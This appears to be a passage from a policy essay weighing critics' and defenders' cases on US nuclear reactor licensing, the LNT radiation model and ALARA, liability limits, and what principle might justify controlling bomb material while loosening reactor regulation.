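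Guerra and Khlaaf defend that extrapolation in a November 2025 report for the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry. They point out that the main international bodies on radiation have repeatedly reviewed the evidence and kept LNT, and they accuse critics of picking the studies that suit them. They add that threshold models lack robust human data at low doses. Executive Order 14300 called LNT "flawed," but in July 2026 the NRC declined to drop it, writing that "no consensus-supported, regulation ready alternative model" exists.

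The linear no-threshold (LNT) model of radiation risk is a reasonable default for now, but accepting it doesn't determine how much to spend on avoiding doses whose effects are too small to detect.

### When is a dose low enough?

A regulator who accepts LNT, and so believes every dose is dangerous, can still use it to decide when shielding costs too much. If society will pay $10 million to prevent a death, then preventing the five deaths in the example is worth $50 million, or $500 for each person spared a millisievert. Shielding that prevents those deaths is therefore worth buying at $5 million but not at $500 million.

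Devanney says American regulators don't reason this way. If the only test is what a company can afford, any invention that makes reactors cheaper lets regulators add requirements, so nuclear power can never undercut its competitors. When fossil fuel prices rose in the 1970s, nuclear costs rose with them, and the requirements stayed when fossil fuels became cheap again.

The written rules are less demanding than this. Since 1975, NRC guidance on routine releases from power plants has called for designers to add equipment if it reduces the surrounding population's dose for less than $1,000 per person-rem (a rem is 10 millisieverts), which limits how far they have to go. Devanney may still be right about what happens in practice. Emily Caffrey, a health physicist at the University of Alabama at Birmingham whom Pappas interviewed, thinks people drove doses as low as possible, and "the 'reasonable'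 part got lost."

Guerra and Khlaaf reply that ALARA is supposed to weigh cost, feasibility and social factors, and that some reductions are too expensive to justify. They argue that officials who minimize doses without weighing the cost should apply the principle better. They also say that ALARA is a process of judgment and doesn't prescribe a particular exposure. But critics also object to this flexibility, because an applicant can't be sure in advance when it has done enough.

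In Devanney's most memorable example, a forklift at a federal laboratory in Idaho dribbled slightly radioactive water along a road. Workers dug up half a mile of blacktop and repaved it with material that was more radioactive than what they had removed. The story illustrates excessive fear well, but it is little evidence about NRC licensing because the laboratory belongs to the Energy Department.

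In July 2026 the NRC proposed to replace ALARA with fixed steps. The limit for a member of the public would stay at 1 millisievert a year above background. Between 0.25 and 1 millisievert, the operator could use a cost-benefit analysis to decide whether to reduce the dose. Below 0.25, it would not have to do anything. The NRC calculates that someone who received the full millisievert every year would have a 20.35% chance of dying of cancer instead of 20%. LNT gives the same increase, since 70 years at 1 millisievert a year is 0.07 sieverts, which at 5% per sievert adds 0.35 percentage points.

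Plants now keep doses much lower than the new steps would require. The current objective for radioactive wastewater, for example, is 0.03 millisieverts a year. Amir Bahadori, who directs the nuclear engineering program at Kansas State University, told Pappas he isn't sure doses will stay so low without regulatory pressure.

ALARA has a stronger justification for workers, whose legal limit is 50 millisieverts a year. David Richardson, who led the worker study, estimates that under the linear model, a career spent at that limit would raise a person's lifetime cancer risk by 20 percentage points. Few workers get close to the limit, partly because of ALARA. Anyone who wants to replace ALARA with fixed limits should therefore want a lower limit for workers, perhaps the 20 millisieverts a year that the Energy Department uses.

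The strongest evidence against the critics is the NRC's own estimate that its change would save the whole industry $9.53 million a year, or about $100,000 for each of the country's roughly 94 power reactors. *Regulating Change and Changing Regulation* (Longstreth, Saunders and colleagues, 2026), a history of NRC reform for the Energy Innovation Reform Project, suggests that such a small saving may not justify the possible loss of public confidence.

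Devanney could answer that the estimate leaves out cheaper reactors that ALARA kept people from designing. Scientists at Idaho National Laboratory did argue in 2025 that raising the workers' radiation limit and dropping ALARA below it would make reactors more competitive. Devanney also blames ALARA for paperwork that increases staffing, and cites three Spanish reactors that ran during the pandemic with 120 of their usual 850 employees. But being able to postpone training and maintenance for a few months doesn't mean a plant can do so permanently. To support his claim that nuclear power is "doomed" under ALARA, Devanney would need to estimate how much ALARA adds to the cost of a new plant, which his essay doesn't do.

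### Does the NRC have a reason to say no?

In Crawford's summary of Devanney's view, most NRC employees joined because they support nuclear power, but they get no credit when a plant opens and all of the blame when one goes wrong. This is plausible, and some of the agency's history supports it. In 1994 the consulting firm Towers Perrin, working for several utilities, found that inspectors often demanded more than the rules required. In its survey, 41% of plant employees reported retribution from the NRC for resisting a request.

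Longstreth and colleagues show that politicians have also punished the agency both for being too lax about safety and for being too rigid. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, a presidential commission accused it of pursuing licensing at the expense of safety. In 1998, Senator Pete Domenici threatened to cut its budget by a third unless it became less rigid and concentrated on the most serious risks. Two years later, the agency had a new inspection system, which both the industry and a prominent safety critic praised. The NRC has a bias toward caution, but Congress can correct that bias without abolishing licensing.

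The NRC's hourly fees burden applicants, but they don't let the agency spend more when a review runs long. Crawford reports a charge of nearly $300 an hour and concludes that delays bring the agency more revenue. But Congress sets the NRC's budget, and a 1990 law made the agency recover at least 90% of it through fees, so extra hours on one application mostly change who pays. The bigger problem is that applicants face an open-ended bill years before they sell any power. Congress responded with the ADVANCE Act of 2024, which required lower fees for advanced reactors until September 2030. The NRC set the 2025 rate for them at $148 an hour, less than half its usual rate.

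Most new reactor developers are small companies, and Longstreth and colleagues warn that one facing bankruptcy may gamble on a risky demonstration rather than close. An accident there could ruin its competitors' reputations even if it injured nobody, so ordinary market discipline works poorly.

Hanson defends the NRC mainly for its openness and independence. He has a personal stake, because Trump fired him from the commission in 2025. The agency publishes its technical documents, holds public meetings and lets outsiders challenge its conclusions. He thinks this wins public acceptance at home and helps American companies sell reactors abroad, where regulators can read the NRC's reasoning. He also asks why the Energy Department's review would be faster if it is as rigorous as the NRC's, and why the public should trust it if it is less rigorous.

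Some of the licensing time goes to procedure that adds no safety, which answers Hanson's question. Longstreth and colleagues say the hearing that the NRC had to hold on every application, even when nobody objected, served no useful purpose. In 2024 the NRC replaced the in-person hearing with written submissions, and Longstreth and colleagues expect this to halve the time the hearing takes.

### What made American reactors expensive?

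The critics' best evidence is from the 1970s. The AEC's caseload of licensing and inspection had grown sixfold in the previous decade while its staff grew by half, and the average wait for a construction permit rose from 13 months in 1966 to 37 months in 1970. Regulators also imposed new rules on plants already under construction, a practice called "backfitting." At the Sequoyah plant in Tennessee, government auditors counted 23 changes that required workers to add a component or tear one out and rebuild it. The plant was supposed to open in 1973 and cost $300 million, but it opened in 1981 and cost $1.7 billion. American prices more than doubled over that period, so the real cost rose by a factor of between two and three.

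Some of the new requirements were dubious. Crawford recounts Devanney's complaint that designers had to assume a main cooling pipe could instantly break in two, although thick steel pipes normally leak first. The assumption led to heavy restraints, shields and emergency pumps. The NRC relaxed part of this requirement in 1987, but by then the companies had built or canceled most of the plants.

Comparing countries can test whether reactors are inherently expensive. *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors* (Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus, 2016) covers 349 reactors in seven countries, 58% of all those ever built. It uses "overnight" costs, which leave out interest, as if each plant were built in one night. American plants begun in the late 1960s cost roughly $600 to $900 per kilowatt of capacity in 2010 dollars. Those still under construction at the time of the Three Mile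 Island accident cost between about $1,800 and $11,000. Costs rose much more slowly in most of the other countries, and in South Korea they fell by about half between the early 1970s and 2008.

The study drew two published replies. *A reply to "Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors"* (Koomey, Hultman and Grubler, 2017) objected that overnight costs leave out the cost of delays and that early demonstration reactors distort the trends. *Cost overruns and financial risk in the construction of nuclear power reactors* (Gilbert, Sovacool and colleagues, 2017) also criticized the study for omitting financing costs and overruns. Lovering and colleagues answered that interest rates vary so much between countries and decades that including them would obscure the comparison. Both sides have a point, since overnight cost better measures what it takes to build a reactor and total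 cost is what a utility must pay. Lovering and colleagues worked at the pro-nuclear Breakthrough Institute, and the Korean numbers came from the industry there, so the size of the Korean decline is less certain than that of the American increase.

The study omits interest, which weakens it as a defense of the NRC, because any interest that built up during licensing delays is a cost of licensing. But South Korea's record also weakens the critics' case. The country has followed the same international advice on radiation, including LNT and ALARA, and still built reactors cheaply. It also built the same designs repeatedly. This suggests that in the United States, changing the rules during construction and building so many different plants did more damage than the theory of radiation behind the rules.

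Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues (2020), in *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction*, traced how the costs of American plants grew, component by component. More than half of the increase between 1976 and 1987 came from "soft" costs outside the reactor hardware, such as engineering and supervising workers. They attributed about 30% of the increase to safety requirements, a rough figure that could be too low because supervisors and engineers spent some of their time satisfying the NRC. If it is even approximately right, most of the increase would have happened without the new safety rules. The team also found that the cost of containment buildings more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, only partly because of regulation. At recent plants, labor productivity was as little as a thirteenth of what the industry had expected.

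The newest large American reactors, Vogtle 3 and 4, also fit this pattern. They cost about $35 billion, more than double the original estimate, after their main contractor went bankrupt and builders had to redo much of their work. Regulation also contributed. Longstreth and colleagues count 180 small design changes during construction, each of which required an NRC amendment. Vogtle needed these amendments because it used the combined license, which Congress and the NRC had introduced to make building easier.

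The direct cost of licensing is small for a plant of that size. At $300 an hour, 1% of a $30 billion project, or $300 million, would pay for a million hours of NRC staff time, about what 500 people work in a year. An applicant's own preparation costs more. NuScale, the first company to get a small reactor design certified, put its spending at about $500 million, much of it on engineering and tests that any careful developer would need. A company can spread the cost of a design over many plants, but it needs the money before it sells the first one. The case for cheaper licensing is therefore much stronger for a startup with a small reactor than for a utility with a large one.

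Lower costs might still not have been enough to get new reactors built. By 2010 utilities had applied to build 28 of them. Then natural gas became cheap, demand for electricity stopped growing, and the accident at Fukushima revived public fears. Utilities gave up on nearly all of the reactors, though the NRC rejected hardly any of them.

### Deaths from reactors, coal and gas

Even so, the critics have a strong point that alternatives such as coal and gas also cause deaths, mostly through air pollution. The safety of energy sources is usually measured in deaths per terawatt-hour, which is roughly the electricity 90,000 American homes use in a year. *What are the safest and cleanest sources of energy?* (Ritchie, 2020) provides the best-known comparison.

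| Source | Deaths per terawatt-hour |
|---|---|
| Coal | 24.6 |
| Gas | 2.8 |
| Nuclear, by Ritchie's count | 0.03 |
| Nuclear, with a much higher toll for Chernobyl | about 0.18 |

The nuclear figure depends on how one counts deaths from the 1986 explosion of the Soviet reactor at Chernobyl, and that count depends partly on LNT. About 30 people died within months, most of them from radiation sickness. Ritchie counts 433 deaths in all. *Estimates of the cancer burden in Europe from radioactive fallout from the Chernobyl accident* (Cardis and colleagues, 2006) added up small doses across the continent and predicted around 16,000 deaths by 2065. The table's last row is that number plus about 2,300 deaths for Fukushima, divided by the roughly 100,000 terawatt-hours that the world's reactors have produced. Even on this count, nuclear power has killed about a fifteenth as many people as gas for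 the same energy, and less than a hundredth as many as coal.

Researchers who estimate deaths from coal also multiply small exposures by large populations, usually without a threshold. Critics of LNT who rely on these estimates have to explain why they accept the method for air pollution but reject it for radiation. One possible reason is that the evidence of harm is better for ordinary air pollution than for very low doses of radiation.

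The Fukushima deaths came almost entirely from the evacuation, which moved some 160,000 people, including nursing-home patients. Crawford says radiation killed nobody there, although the Japanese government has accepted that one worker's fatal lung cancer resulted from his exposure. If exaggerated fear of low doses made the evacuation larger or longer than it should have been, overcaution caused more deaths than radiation did. This is a good argument against assuming that the strictest radiation policy is the safest.

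Guerra and Khlaaf object that nuclear power is safe because of the regulation that critics want to remove. They are right that the safety record comes mostly from closely regulated plants and can't predict how an unregulated industry would perform. Chernobyl, which lacked the strong containment building that American rules require, is a warning. But even with the higher death count for Chernobyl, nuclear deaths would have to rise fifteenfold to match those from gas. A reform could therefore make reactors somewhat more dangerous and still save lives if it led nuclear power to replace enough coal and gas. Some reforms, such as dropping a mandatory hearing, are unlikely to kill anyone, though allowing reactors without containment might.

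According to Crawford, Devanney expects about one serious accident for every 3,000 years of reactor operation, which fits the record if each of the three reactors that melted at Fukushima is counted separately. At that rate, the world's present fleet of more than 400 reactors would have an accident about every seven years. If nuclear power supplied most of the world's electricity, there would be one every year or two. Devanney wants the industry to admit this and the public to accept it, as people accept plane crashes.

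The death rate might remain low, but the public has reacted far more strongly to reactor accidents than to plane crashes. The Three Mile Island accident released little radiation and killed nobody, yet the NRC issued no new operating licenses until the following February and spent years adding requirements. The death rate also omits contaminated land and lost property, and the Price-Anderson Act limits how much the industry must pay for them. A government that wants many more reactors therefore has reason to prevent even accidents that kill no one.

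### Where reform stands

The critics have already won much of what they asked for. The ADVANCE Act lowered fees and told the NRC to avoid "unnecessarily" limiting nuclear power, and in January 2025 the agency added "enabling" the use of nuclear power to its mission. Executive Order 14300, issued that May, adopted the critics' diagnosis almost completely. It accused the NRC of trying to protect Americans from "the most remote risks" while ignoring the risks of other energy sources. It also ordered the agency to cap its fees and to decide on any application to build and run a new reactor within 18 months.

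Guerra and Khlaaf call the NRC's licensing deadlines arbitrary, especially for designs with no safety record. Longstreth and colleagues worry that the NRC may delay the start of the review period, as other agencies sometimes did when they faced short deadlines without enough staff. The NRC reportedly lost more than a tenth of its workforce in the first year of Trump's second term.

By July 2026 the order had led to more than 25 rulemakings. The biggest, the licensing overhaul that Patel described, came out that month alongside the proposal on ALARA. The ALARA change was still pending at the end of August, according to *Nuclear regulator prepares to abandon decades-old radiation safety rule* (Brumfiel, 2026). The Energy Department had already dropped both ALARA and LNT from its own rules in January.

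The October rule on designs already authorized by the Energy Department or the military was the first major change to reactor regulations that the NRC finalized under the order, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026). It doesn't go as far as the order, in which Trump wanted the NRC to review only new risks and not revisit what the other department had settled. The NRC says applicants must still show how the earlier approval satisfies its requirements and account for any change in the design, the site or the hazards. This partly answers Hanson's fear that the commission could be bypassed. It also gives Devanney some of the testing he wants, since a developer can now build a prototype first and use the results.

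Licensing had begun to speed up before these rules took effect. The NRC finished its technical review of TerraPower's reactor in Kemmerer, Wyoming, in 18 months, nine months early and 11% under budget. In November 2026 it issued a construction permit for four small gas-cooled reactors at a Dow chemical site in Texas (World Nuclear News, *US issues landmark construction permit for Texas SMR plant*, 2026). According to the NRC (2026), this was the first permit for a high-temperature gas-cooled reactor in nearly 60 years and the third for an advanced reactor in 2026.

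The agency did all this while LNT and ALARA were still in its rules, so neither one makes a quick review impossible. A quick review doesn't show that the plants will be affordable, though. The companies still need operating licenses, and a lot can go wrong during construction, as it did in the 1970s.

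## What principle could separate reactor safety from weapons control?

If the critics are right that reactor licensing causes more deaths than it prevents by keeping coal and gas plants running, someone could make a similar complaint about plutonium controls. Those controls also require companies to get permission in advance, and they guard against something that has never happened, a terrorist nuclear bomb made from stolen material. People who reject reactor licensing but accept plutonium controls need a principle that separates the two. It could depend on how bad the worst outcome is, whether anyone could pay for the damage afterwards, or whether people cause it by accident or on purpose. It could also depend on how much a rule burdens honest users, whether the government controls a material or an activity, or which jobs belong to the state alone.

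### How bad the worst outcome is

Adam Thierer, who works at the free-market R Street Institute, comes closer than most critics of licensing to holding both positions and giving a reason. In the institute's *Weekend Interview*, he called nuclear power "the ultimate example" of a technology that excessive precaution had nearly ended. Yet Thierer (2016), in *Permissionless Innovation*, accepted that governments restrict "the possession of uranium and bazookas." His general rule is that people may try new technologies without permission, and that anyone who wants to stop them must justify doing so. He allows an exception for harm that is "highly probable, tangible, immediate, irreversible, and catastrophic."

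He presumably meant enriched uranium, since Americans can legally own small amounts of natural uranium. But even HEU fails his test if the harm has to meet all five conditions. Police have caught smugglers with small amounts of HEU, but nobody has ever set off a bomb made from stolen material, so such an attack isn't highly probable in any given year. Whether the harm would be immediate depends on the starting material. The IAEA assumes that a government could turn HEU metal into weapon parts in seven to ten days, but that starting from LEU could take up to a year. A country still building its first enrichment plant would need longer still.

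Thierer could answer that an attack would become highly probable if anyone could buy HEU. That is a reasonable way to read the test, but then he has to judge reactors the same way, by what would happen if the government stopped licensing them. At Devanney's estimate of one serious accident for every 3,000 years of reactor operation, America's 94 reactors would have one about every 32 years, and he based that estimate on regulated reactors. A meltdown also develops within hours or days, so reactors fit the test better than bombs do on both probability and speed.

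Reactor accidents are also hard to undo. About 309 square kilometers around Fukushima were still closed to residents in December 2025, according to Nippon.com's *The State of Fukushima's Recovery 15 Years after 3/11* (2026). Officials had reopened 26 hectares that year, less than a thousandth of the area still closed. The three damaged reactors contain some 880 tons of melted fuel, and a robotic arm recovered less than four grams in its first two attempts.

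Only the word "catastrophic" clearly separates the two dangers. The HEU bomb that destroyed Hiroshima killed roughly 70,000 to 140,000 people by the end of 1945. Even the high estimate for Chernobyl is about 16,000 deaths, spread over decades and across a continent. A nuclear explosion could also start a war.

Thierer doesn't always insist on all five conditions. He leaves out "highly probable" in the sentence that introduces the test, and three pages later he writes of outcomes that are "immediate, irreversible, or catastrophic," which would include reactor accidents. Critics of licensing would do better with what he calls an "anti-catastrophe principle," if they set the threshold for catastrophe somewhere between a meltdown and the loss of a city. That would justify weapons control but not reactor licensing. But they need a reason other than severity for putting the threshold there and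 not below Chernobyl. Thierer himself goes on to recommend benefit-cost analysis, which also considers probability and cost.

### Whether anyone could pay afterwards

Many risky businesses need no federal license, partly because the threat of a lawsuit makes them careful. Write $x$ for what a company spends on safety, $p(x)$ for the chance of an accident at that level of spending, and $h$ for the harm. A company that must pay for all the harm will choose $x$ to minimize

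$$x + p(x)\,h$$

which is also the total cost to society. If the company can lose only some smaller amount $a$, it minimizes $x + p(x)\,a$ instead and spends too little on safety.

In *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1983; final version 1984), Shavell named four considerations for choosing between lawsuits and regulation: whether the company or the regulator knows more about the risk, whether the company could pay for all the harm, whether it might escape being sued, and what each system costs to run.

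A large reactor can cause more damage than its owner is able to pay for. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, each American reactor site carries $500 million of private liability insurance, the most that insurers will sell. If the damage is greater, the owners of all 95 reactors in the pool share the rest, up to about $158 million per reactor plus a 5% surcharge. The total is about $16.3 billion for one accident, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025). Owners pay no more than $24.7 million a year per reactor, so collecting the full amount could take more than six years. If the damage exceeded the cap, Congress would decide whether the victims got more. The largest payout so far, for Three Mile Island, was about $71 million.

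Fukushima cost far more. The Japan Times (2023) reported that the Japanese government expected the bonds that support compensation payments to reach ¥15.4 trillion, about $106 billion at that year's exchange rate. The Congressional Research Service puts the liability limit for a similar American accident, in which three reactors release radiation, at $47.8 billion, less than half as much.

Decommissioning the plant is a separate expense and should cost another ¥8 trillion, according to Nation Thailand's *TEPCO books 903-B.-yen special loss over N-plant decommissioning* (TEPCO owns the plant). American owners insure separately for cleaning up their own sites, but the required minimum is only $1.06 billion, according to the NRC's *Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*. Most of the Japanese decommissioning bill is still to come. The Asahi Shimbun's *12.1 trillion yen spent so far on Fukushima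 nuclear disaster* (2022) reported that auditors had counted ¥7.1 trillion in compensation by March 2022 but only ¥1.7 trillion for decommissioning and contaminated water. A private think tank's 2019 scenario, cited by Deccan Herald, put the final total at ¥41 trillion.

An owner has less reason to spend money on safety when its liability is smaller than the harm an accident would do. Suppose a backup pump would lower the chance of an accident by 1 in 1,000 over a plant's life, and the accident would do $100 billion of damage outside the plant. On average, the pump would prevent $100 million of damage to the neighbors. It would save the insurance pool an average of $16.3 million, of which the owner's share is only about $166,000. The owner could also lose the plant itself, worth perhaps $10 billion, so the pump would save it another $10 million on average. If the pump costs $50 million, the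 owner has no financial reason to buy it, even though it would prevent more damage than it costs.

One answer is to lift the cap on liability. In *Determining the Price of Price-Anderson*, published in a magazine of the libertarian Cato Institute, Heyes (2002) argued that private investors generally choose well if they face the full consequences of their actions. But Japanese law sets no cap on what a reactor's owner owes, and the state still had to put up the money because TEPCO could not pay. Government auditors calculate that the state will get it back in fiscal 2050 at the earliest, or 15 years later if TEPCO's share price stays where it is (日本時事新聞, *東電の賠償に充てた国の資金、回収は最短2050年度*, 2026).

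Victims may also have trouble suing. If someone spends a lifetime at the NRC's public dose limit and develops cancer, the chance that radiation caused it is less than 2% by the agency's estimate, and courts normally require more than 50%. Evacuees have a clearer claim, but they haven't won much either. In September 2026 an Osaka court awarded about ¥90 million to some of 221 evacuees who had asked for ¥2.9 billion, according to *日本一法院判决东电赔偿福岛核事故避难者* (张, 2026), a report for the Chinese news agency Xinhua. In 2025 the Tokyo High Court had overturned an order that TEPCO's former executives pay ¥13 trillion, because they could not reasonably have predicted the tsunami. The Osaka court also found that the government owed nothing, since stricter supervision would hardly have prevented the accident. If the court was right about supervision, Fukushima is weak evidence for licensing as well as for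 lawsuits.

Shavell's remaining considerations favor the critics of licensing. Lawsuits cost little until something goes wrong, whereas licensing costs money every year. A company also usually knows its own plant better than a regulator, though it may not share what it knows. Newsday reported that the president of Chubu Electric, a Japanese utility, admitted its workers had used inappropriate seismic data in a safety review.

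Those responsible for a nuclear bombing would be even less able to pay for the damage than a reactor operator, because a terrorist group has few assets to seize and no security contractor could pay for a destroyed city. But a rule that the government should license whatever nobody can pay for would also cover large reactors, so it doesn't justify supporting nonproliferation while opposing reactor licensing. Shavell (1984), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, found that combining liability and regulation is generally better than relying on either alone, and the United States does roughly that.

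The same reasoning does support exempting some small reactors. If insurers will cover the worst accident a reactor could have, its neighbors have much less need for a federal license. Current law doesn't require that much insurance. The owner of a reactor under 100 megawatts has to buy between $4.5 million and $74 million of coverage, the government pays for damage above that, and total liability is capped at $560 million. A company that wants its small reactor exempted should first have to insure it for the full cost of an accident.

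### Accident and malice

The critics might say instead that the government should deal with enemies but leave owners responsible for accidents. In his interview, Thierer similarly distinguishes weaponized robots from tools that merely introduce new risks.

Reactor safety and weapons control differ in ways that give good reason to treat them differently. Engineers can estimate how often pumps fail, and adding a second pump makes a failure less likely. An intelligent enemy looks for whatever the engineers overlooked, so past experience is a poor guide. Reactor owners also have a strong financial reason to avoid accidents, whereas bomb makers intend to cause harm.

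However, a saboteur can cause a meltdown deliberately, so a critic who relies on this principle has to support keeping armed guards at ordinary power plants, where Devanney would reduce security to normal industrial levels. Guards may not be enough. Backup cooling and a strong containment building protect people whether a pipe breaks or someone blows it up, so a regulator who worries about saboteurs has to review much of the same equipment as one who worries about accidents.

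This principle is also hard to apply to governments. A country that enriches uranium for its reactors hasn't attacked anyone, and its leaders may sincerely intend never to build a bomb. Arms controllers worry that later leaders will change their minds. To address that worry, the principle would have to cover anything that someone could someday use to kill many people deliberately, which would include a reactor full of radioactive waste.

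### What honest users lose

A rule needs less justification if it restricts few people. Highly enriched uranium (HEU) has few legitimate uses, mainly in naval reactors, some research reactors and the production of medical isotopes. Most research reactors can manage without it, and operators have converted or shut down more than a hundred that once used it. Keeping HEU off the open market therefore deprives the public of almost nothing.

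Reactor licensing affects far more people, though its direct cost is small. The NRC's budget for 2026 is $971.5 million, according to the American Nuclear Society's *NRC news*. If all of it were spent on power reactors, it would add about an eighth of a cent to each kilowatt-hour they produce. The larger harm comes from reactors that are never built. A one-gigawatt reactor produces about 8 terawatt-hours a year. By Ritchie's averages, generating that much electricity from gas kills about 22 people, and generating it from coal kills about 200. Thierer quotes the law professor Cass Sunstein, who warns against averting one catastrophe by steps that create another, and burning coal in place of nuclear power gives the critics a strong example.

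The effect of enrichment controls on civilian nuclear power depends on the kind of control. Acton points out that enrichment is typically no more than 5% of the cost of electricity, and that the most expensive supplier sets the price. So even if GE Hitachi's laser plant would have worked well, consumers would have lost little had the NRC refused to license it. But a ban on all enrichment would leave most of the world's reactors without fuel. Reprocessing is easier to give up for now, because fresh uranium has generally been cheaper than recycled plutonium. That could change if uranium became scarce or if reactors that breed their own fuel succeeded.

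A government can't use this principle alone to decide what to control, since a rule may impose little burden and still be useless. The principle would also justify keeping any reactor rule that worked and imposed little burden. It still helps explain why a sensible person might be stricter about HEU than about reactors even if the two were equally dangerous.

### Controlling the material

In 1946 a board of consultants led by David Lilienthal, head of the Tennessee Valley Authority, wrote *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* for the State Department (Lilienthal, Barnard and colleagues, 1946). The Acheson-Lilienthal report, as it is better known, sorted nuclear work into "safe" and "dangerous" activities according to the risk that they would lead to bombs, not the risk of accidents.

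The board regarded an activity as dangerous if it solved one of the main problems of making a bomb, or could do so after subtle changes. Those problems were getting the raw material, producing enough good plutonium or uranium-235, and making a weapon from it. It classed mining, enrichment, plutonium production and separation, and research on atomic explosives as dangerous, and small research reactors and the use of radioactive tracers in medicine as safe. Power reactors were "more marginal," but the board accepted them if they ran on "denatured" fuel, in which another isotope makes the fissile material unsuitable for bombs. LEU is a modern example.

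Under the board's plan, an international authority would do the dangerous work and own or lease the world's uranium and thorium. Countries and companies could do the rest. Like today's critics, the board wanted narrow controls. It thought a complete international monopoly would be hard to live under, and that a ban on all atomic energy would "overwhelm the capacity and the endurance of men."

Limits on a material are also easier to enforce than limits on its purpose. The Acheson-Lilienthal report argued that if only the authority could lawfully own uranium ore, anyone else who opened a mine would be breaking the law, whatever their stated purpose, and the mine itself would be a "red light." The American thresholds for guarding plutonium and HEU also depend on the material's weight, not on the owner's plans.

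The board concluded that the facts ruled out "any reasonable reliance upon inspection as the primary safeguard" if countries ran the dangerous plants themselves.

 

The Soviet Union rejected the U.S. plan based on the Acheson-Lilienthal report. The Non-Proliferation Treaty later adopted national ownership with international inspection, which is largely the arrangement that the report's board had distrusted. Critics who rely on the IAEA therefore depend on a method that the board, which devised this principle, thought too weak on its own.

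Controlling weapons-usable material separates reactors from bombs fairly well. It puts HEU and separated plutonium under tight control and leaves fresh reactor fuel nearly unrestricted. But an enrichment plant may hold only natural uranium and LEU, so the principle also has to cover equipment that can make weapons-usable material.

Power reactors also need some weapons controls. The board accepted them only with "a minimum of reasonable supervision of their design, construction, and operation," because an owner could hide uranium in the reactor's structure and turn it into plutonium. An ordinary modern reactor makes plutonium without any hidden uranium, so someone has to keep track of its used fuel, though this takes much less work than a safety review.

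The board correctly warned that the line between safe and dangerous "will not stay fixed." It had hoped that denaturing would work for plutonium as well as uranium, but in 1962 the United States successfully tested a bomb made with plutonium it later described as reactor-grade. The board also noted that enrichment plants were enormous and used vast amounts of power, but that this was "not a law of nature." Centrifuge plants are now much smaller and use far less electricity. A government that controls nuclear materials therefore has to keep reassessing which materials and machines need control.

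### The state's monopoly on force

Max Weber defined the state by its successful claim to a monopoly on the legitimate use of physical force. Someone who thinks the state should do little beyond maintaining that monopoly could want it to keep bombs out of private hands but leave reactors to owners, insurers and courts. Thierer's pairing of uranium with bazookas suggests this view, although he doesn't develop it.

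This principle lets the critics hold both positions, at least within one country. Even there, the government's monopoly is less strict than it sounds, since private contractors make HEU fuel for the Navy under license. No such monopoly exists between countries. Nonproliferation requires most governments to give up a weapon that a few others keep, and Weber's definition doesn't explain why Brazil should accept this from the United States. The 1946 board's answer was an international authority that would hold the dangerous plants on behalf of everyone, but no such authority exists.

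The principle also depends on a narrow definition of force. A company that spreads radioactive cesium over a neighbor's farm, even by accident, has harmed him without his consent. Many people who want a minimal state would let the state prevent such harm, and they would then have to decide how likely the harm must be before the state intervenes.

### Probability, loss and cost

Severity, probability and the cost of control fit into one inequality. A government should require permission in advance when

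$$(p_0 - p_1) \times L > C$$

where $p_0$ is the yearly chance of disaster without the rule, $p_1$ is the chance with it, $L$ is the loss, and $C$ is the yearly cost of the rule, including whatever useful things it prevents. The numbers below are only illustrations.

Suppose a rule on backup cooling halves a reactor's chance of a serious accident, from 1 in 3,000 a year to 1 in 6,000. Suppose also that an accident costs $150 billion, a little less than Japan's official estimates for Fukushima imply. The rule is then worth

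$$\frac{1}{6{,}000} \times \$150\ \text{billion} = \$25\ \text{million a year}$$

for each reactor. It passes if it costs $10 million a year and fails if it costs $50 million.

Now suppose that guards and accounting cut the yearly chance that someone steals HEU and destroys a city center from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000. If 100,000 people would die, at $10 million each, and the other damage would be as large again, the loss is $2 trillion. The controls are worth

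$$0.0009 \times \$2\ \text{trillion} = \$1.8\ \text{billion a year}$$

and pass easily if they cost $500 million. But if the chance without them were only 1 in 10,000, then even perfect controls would be worth just $200 million a year, and they would fail. Strict control of HEU doesn't pass automatically, as many people on both sides seem to assume.

Nobody knows the probability of either disaster. Engineers have some record to work from, roughly 20,000 reactor-years of operation worldwide, whereas estimates of nuclear terrorism are mostly guesses. The difference in losses is more certain. In these examples, a bomb causes about thirteen times the loss of a reactor accident. To prevent the same expected loss, a dollar spent guarding highly enriched uranium therefore has to reduce the probability of disaster only a thirteenth as much as a dollar spent on reactor safety.

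Delay can matter more than any single rule. A safety review that halves a reactor's accident risk is worth about $1.5 billion over the reactor's 60-year life, ignoring interest. A one-year delay for the review causes extra deaths that cost about $220 million if a gas plant fills the gap and about $2 billion if a coal plant does, so the review is worthwhile only if the replacement is gas. A review that lowers the risk by only 5% is worth $150 million, less than the cost of the delay in either case. The critics' case therefore depends heavily on how much a license improves safety and on which fuel replaces the reactor during the delay.

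### Four facilities

A power reactor that runs on low-enriched uranium is dangerous mainly because of accidents. An enrichment plant can't melt down, but it could make bomb material. A research reactor that runs on highly enriched uranium is usually too small for a disaster on the scale of Fukushima, though its fuel may be worth stealing. A reprocessing plant poses both accident and weapons risks. In 1957 a waste tank exploded at the Soviet Mayak plant, and the authorities evacuated about 10,000 people.

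The table shows where each principle calls for permission or control in advance.

| Principle | Power reactor on LEU | Enrichment plant | Research reactor on HEU | Reprocessing plant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm meets all five of Thierer's conditions | No | No | No | No |
| Harm could include the loss of a city | No | Yes | Yes, if it holds enough HEU | Yes |
| Nobody could pay for the harm | Yes, if large | Yes | Yes | Yes |
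| Someone could cause the harm on purpose | Guards and some design review | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Control costs honest users little | Cheap rules only | Yes, short of a ban | Yes, where LEU would do | Yes, for now |
| Material is usable in weapons | Tracking of used fuel | Only if equipment counts | Yes | Yes |
| Force belongs to the state | No | Yes, if it could make HEU | Yes | Yes |
| Benefit of control exceeds its cost | Rules that cut risk cheaply | Probably | Probably | Probably |

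An advocate who opposes reactor licensing but wants firm control of bomb material needs a principle with a "no" in the first column and a "yes" in the others. The loss-of-a-city threshold and the state's monopoly on force both fit, and control of materials comes close. Devanney wouldn't accept all of these controls, because he would let any treaty member enrich and reprocess under inspection. The tests based on payment, deliberate harm, and benefit and cost all justify some licensing or review of large reactors.

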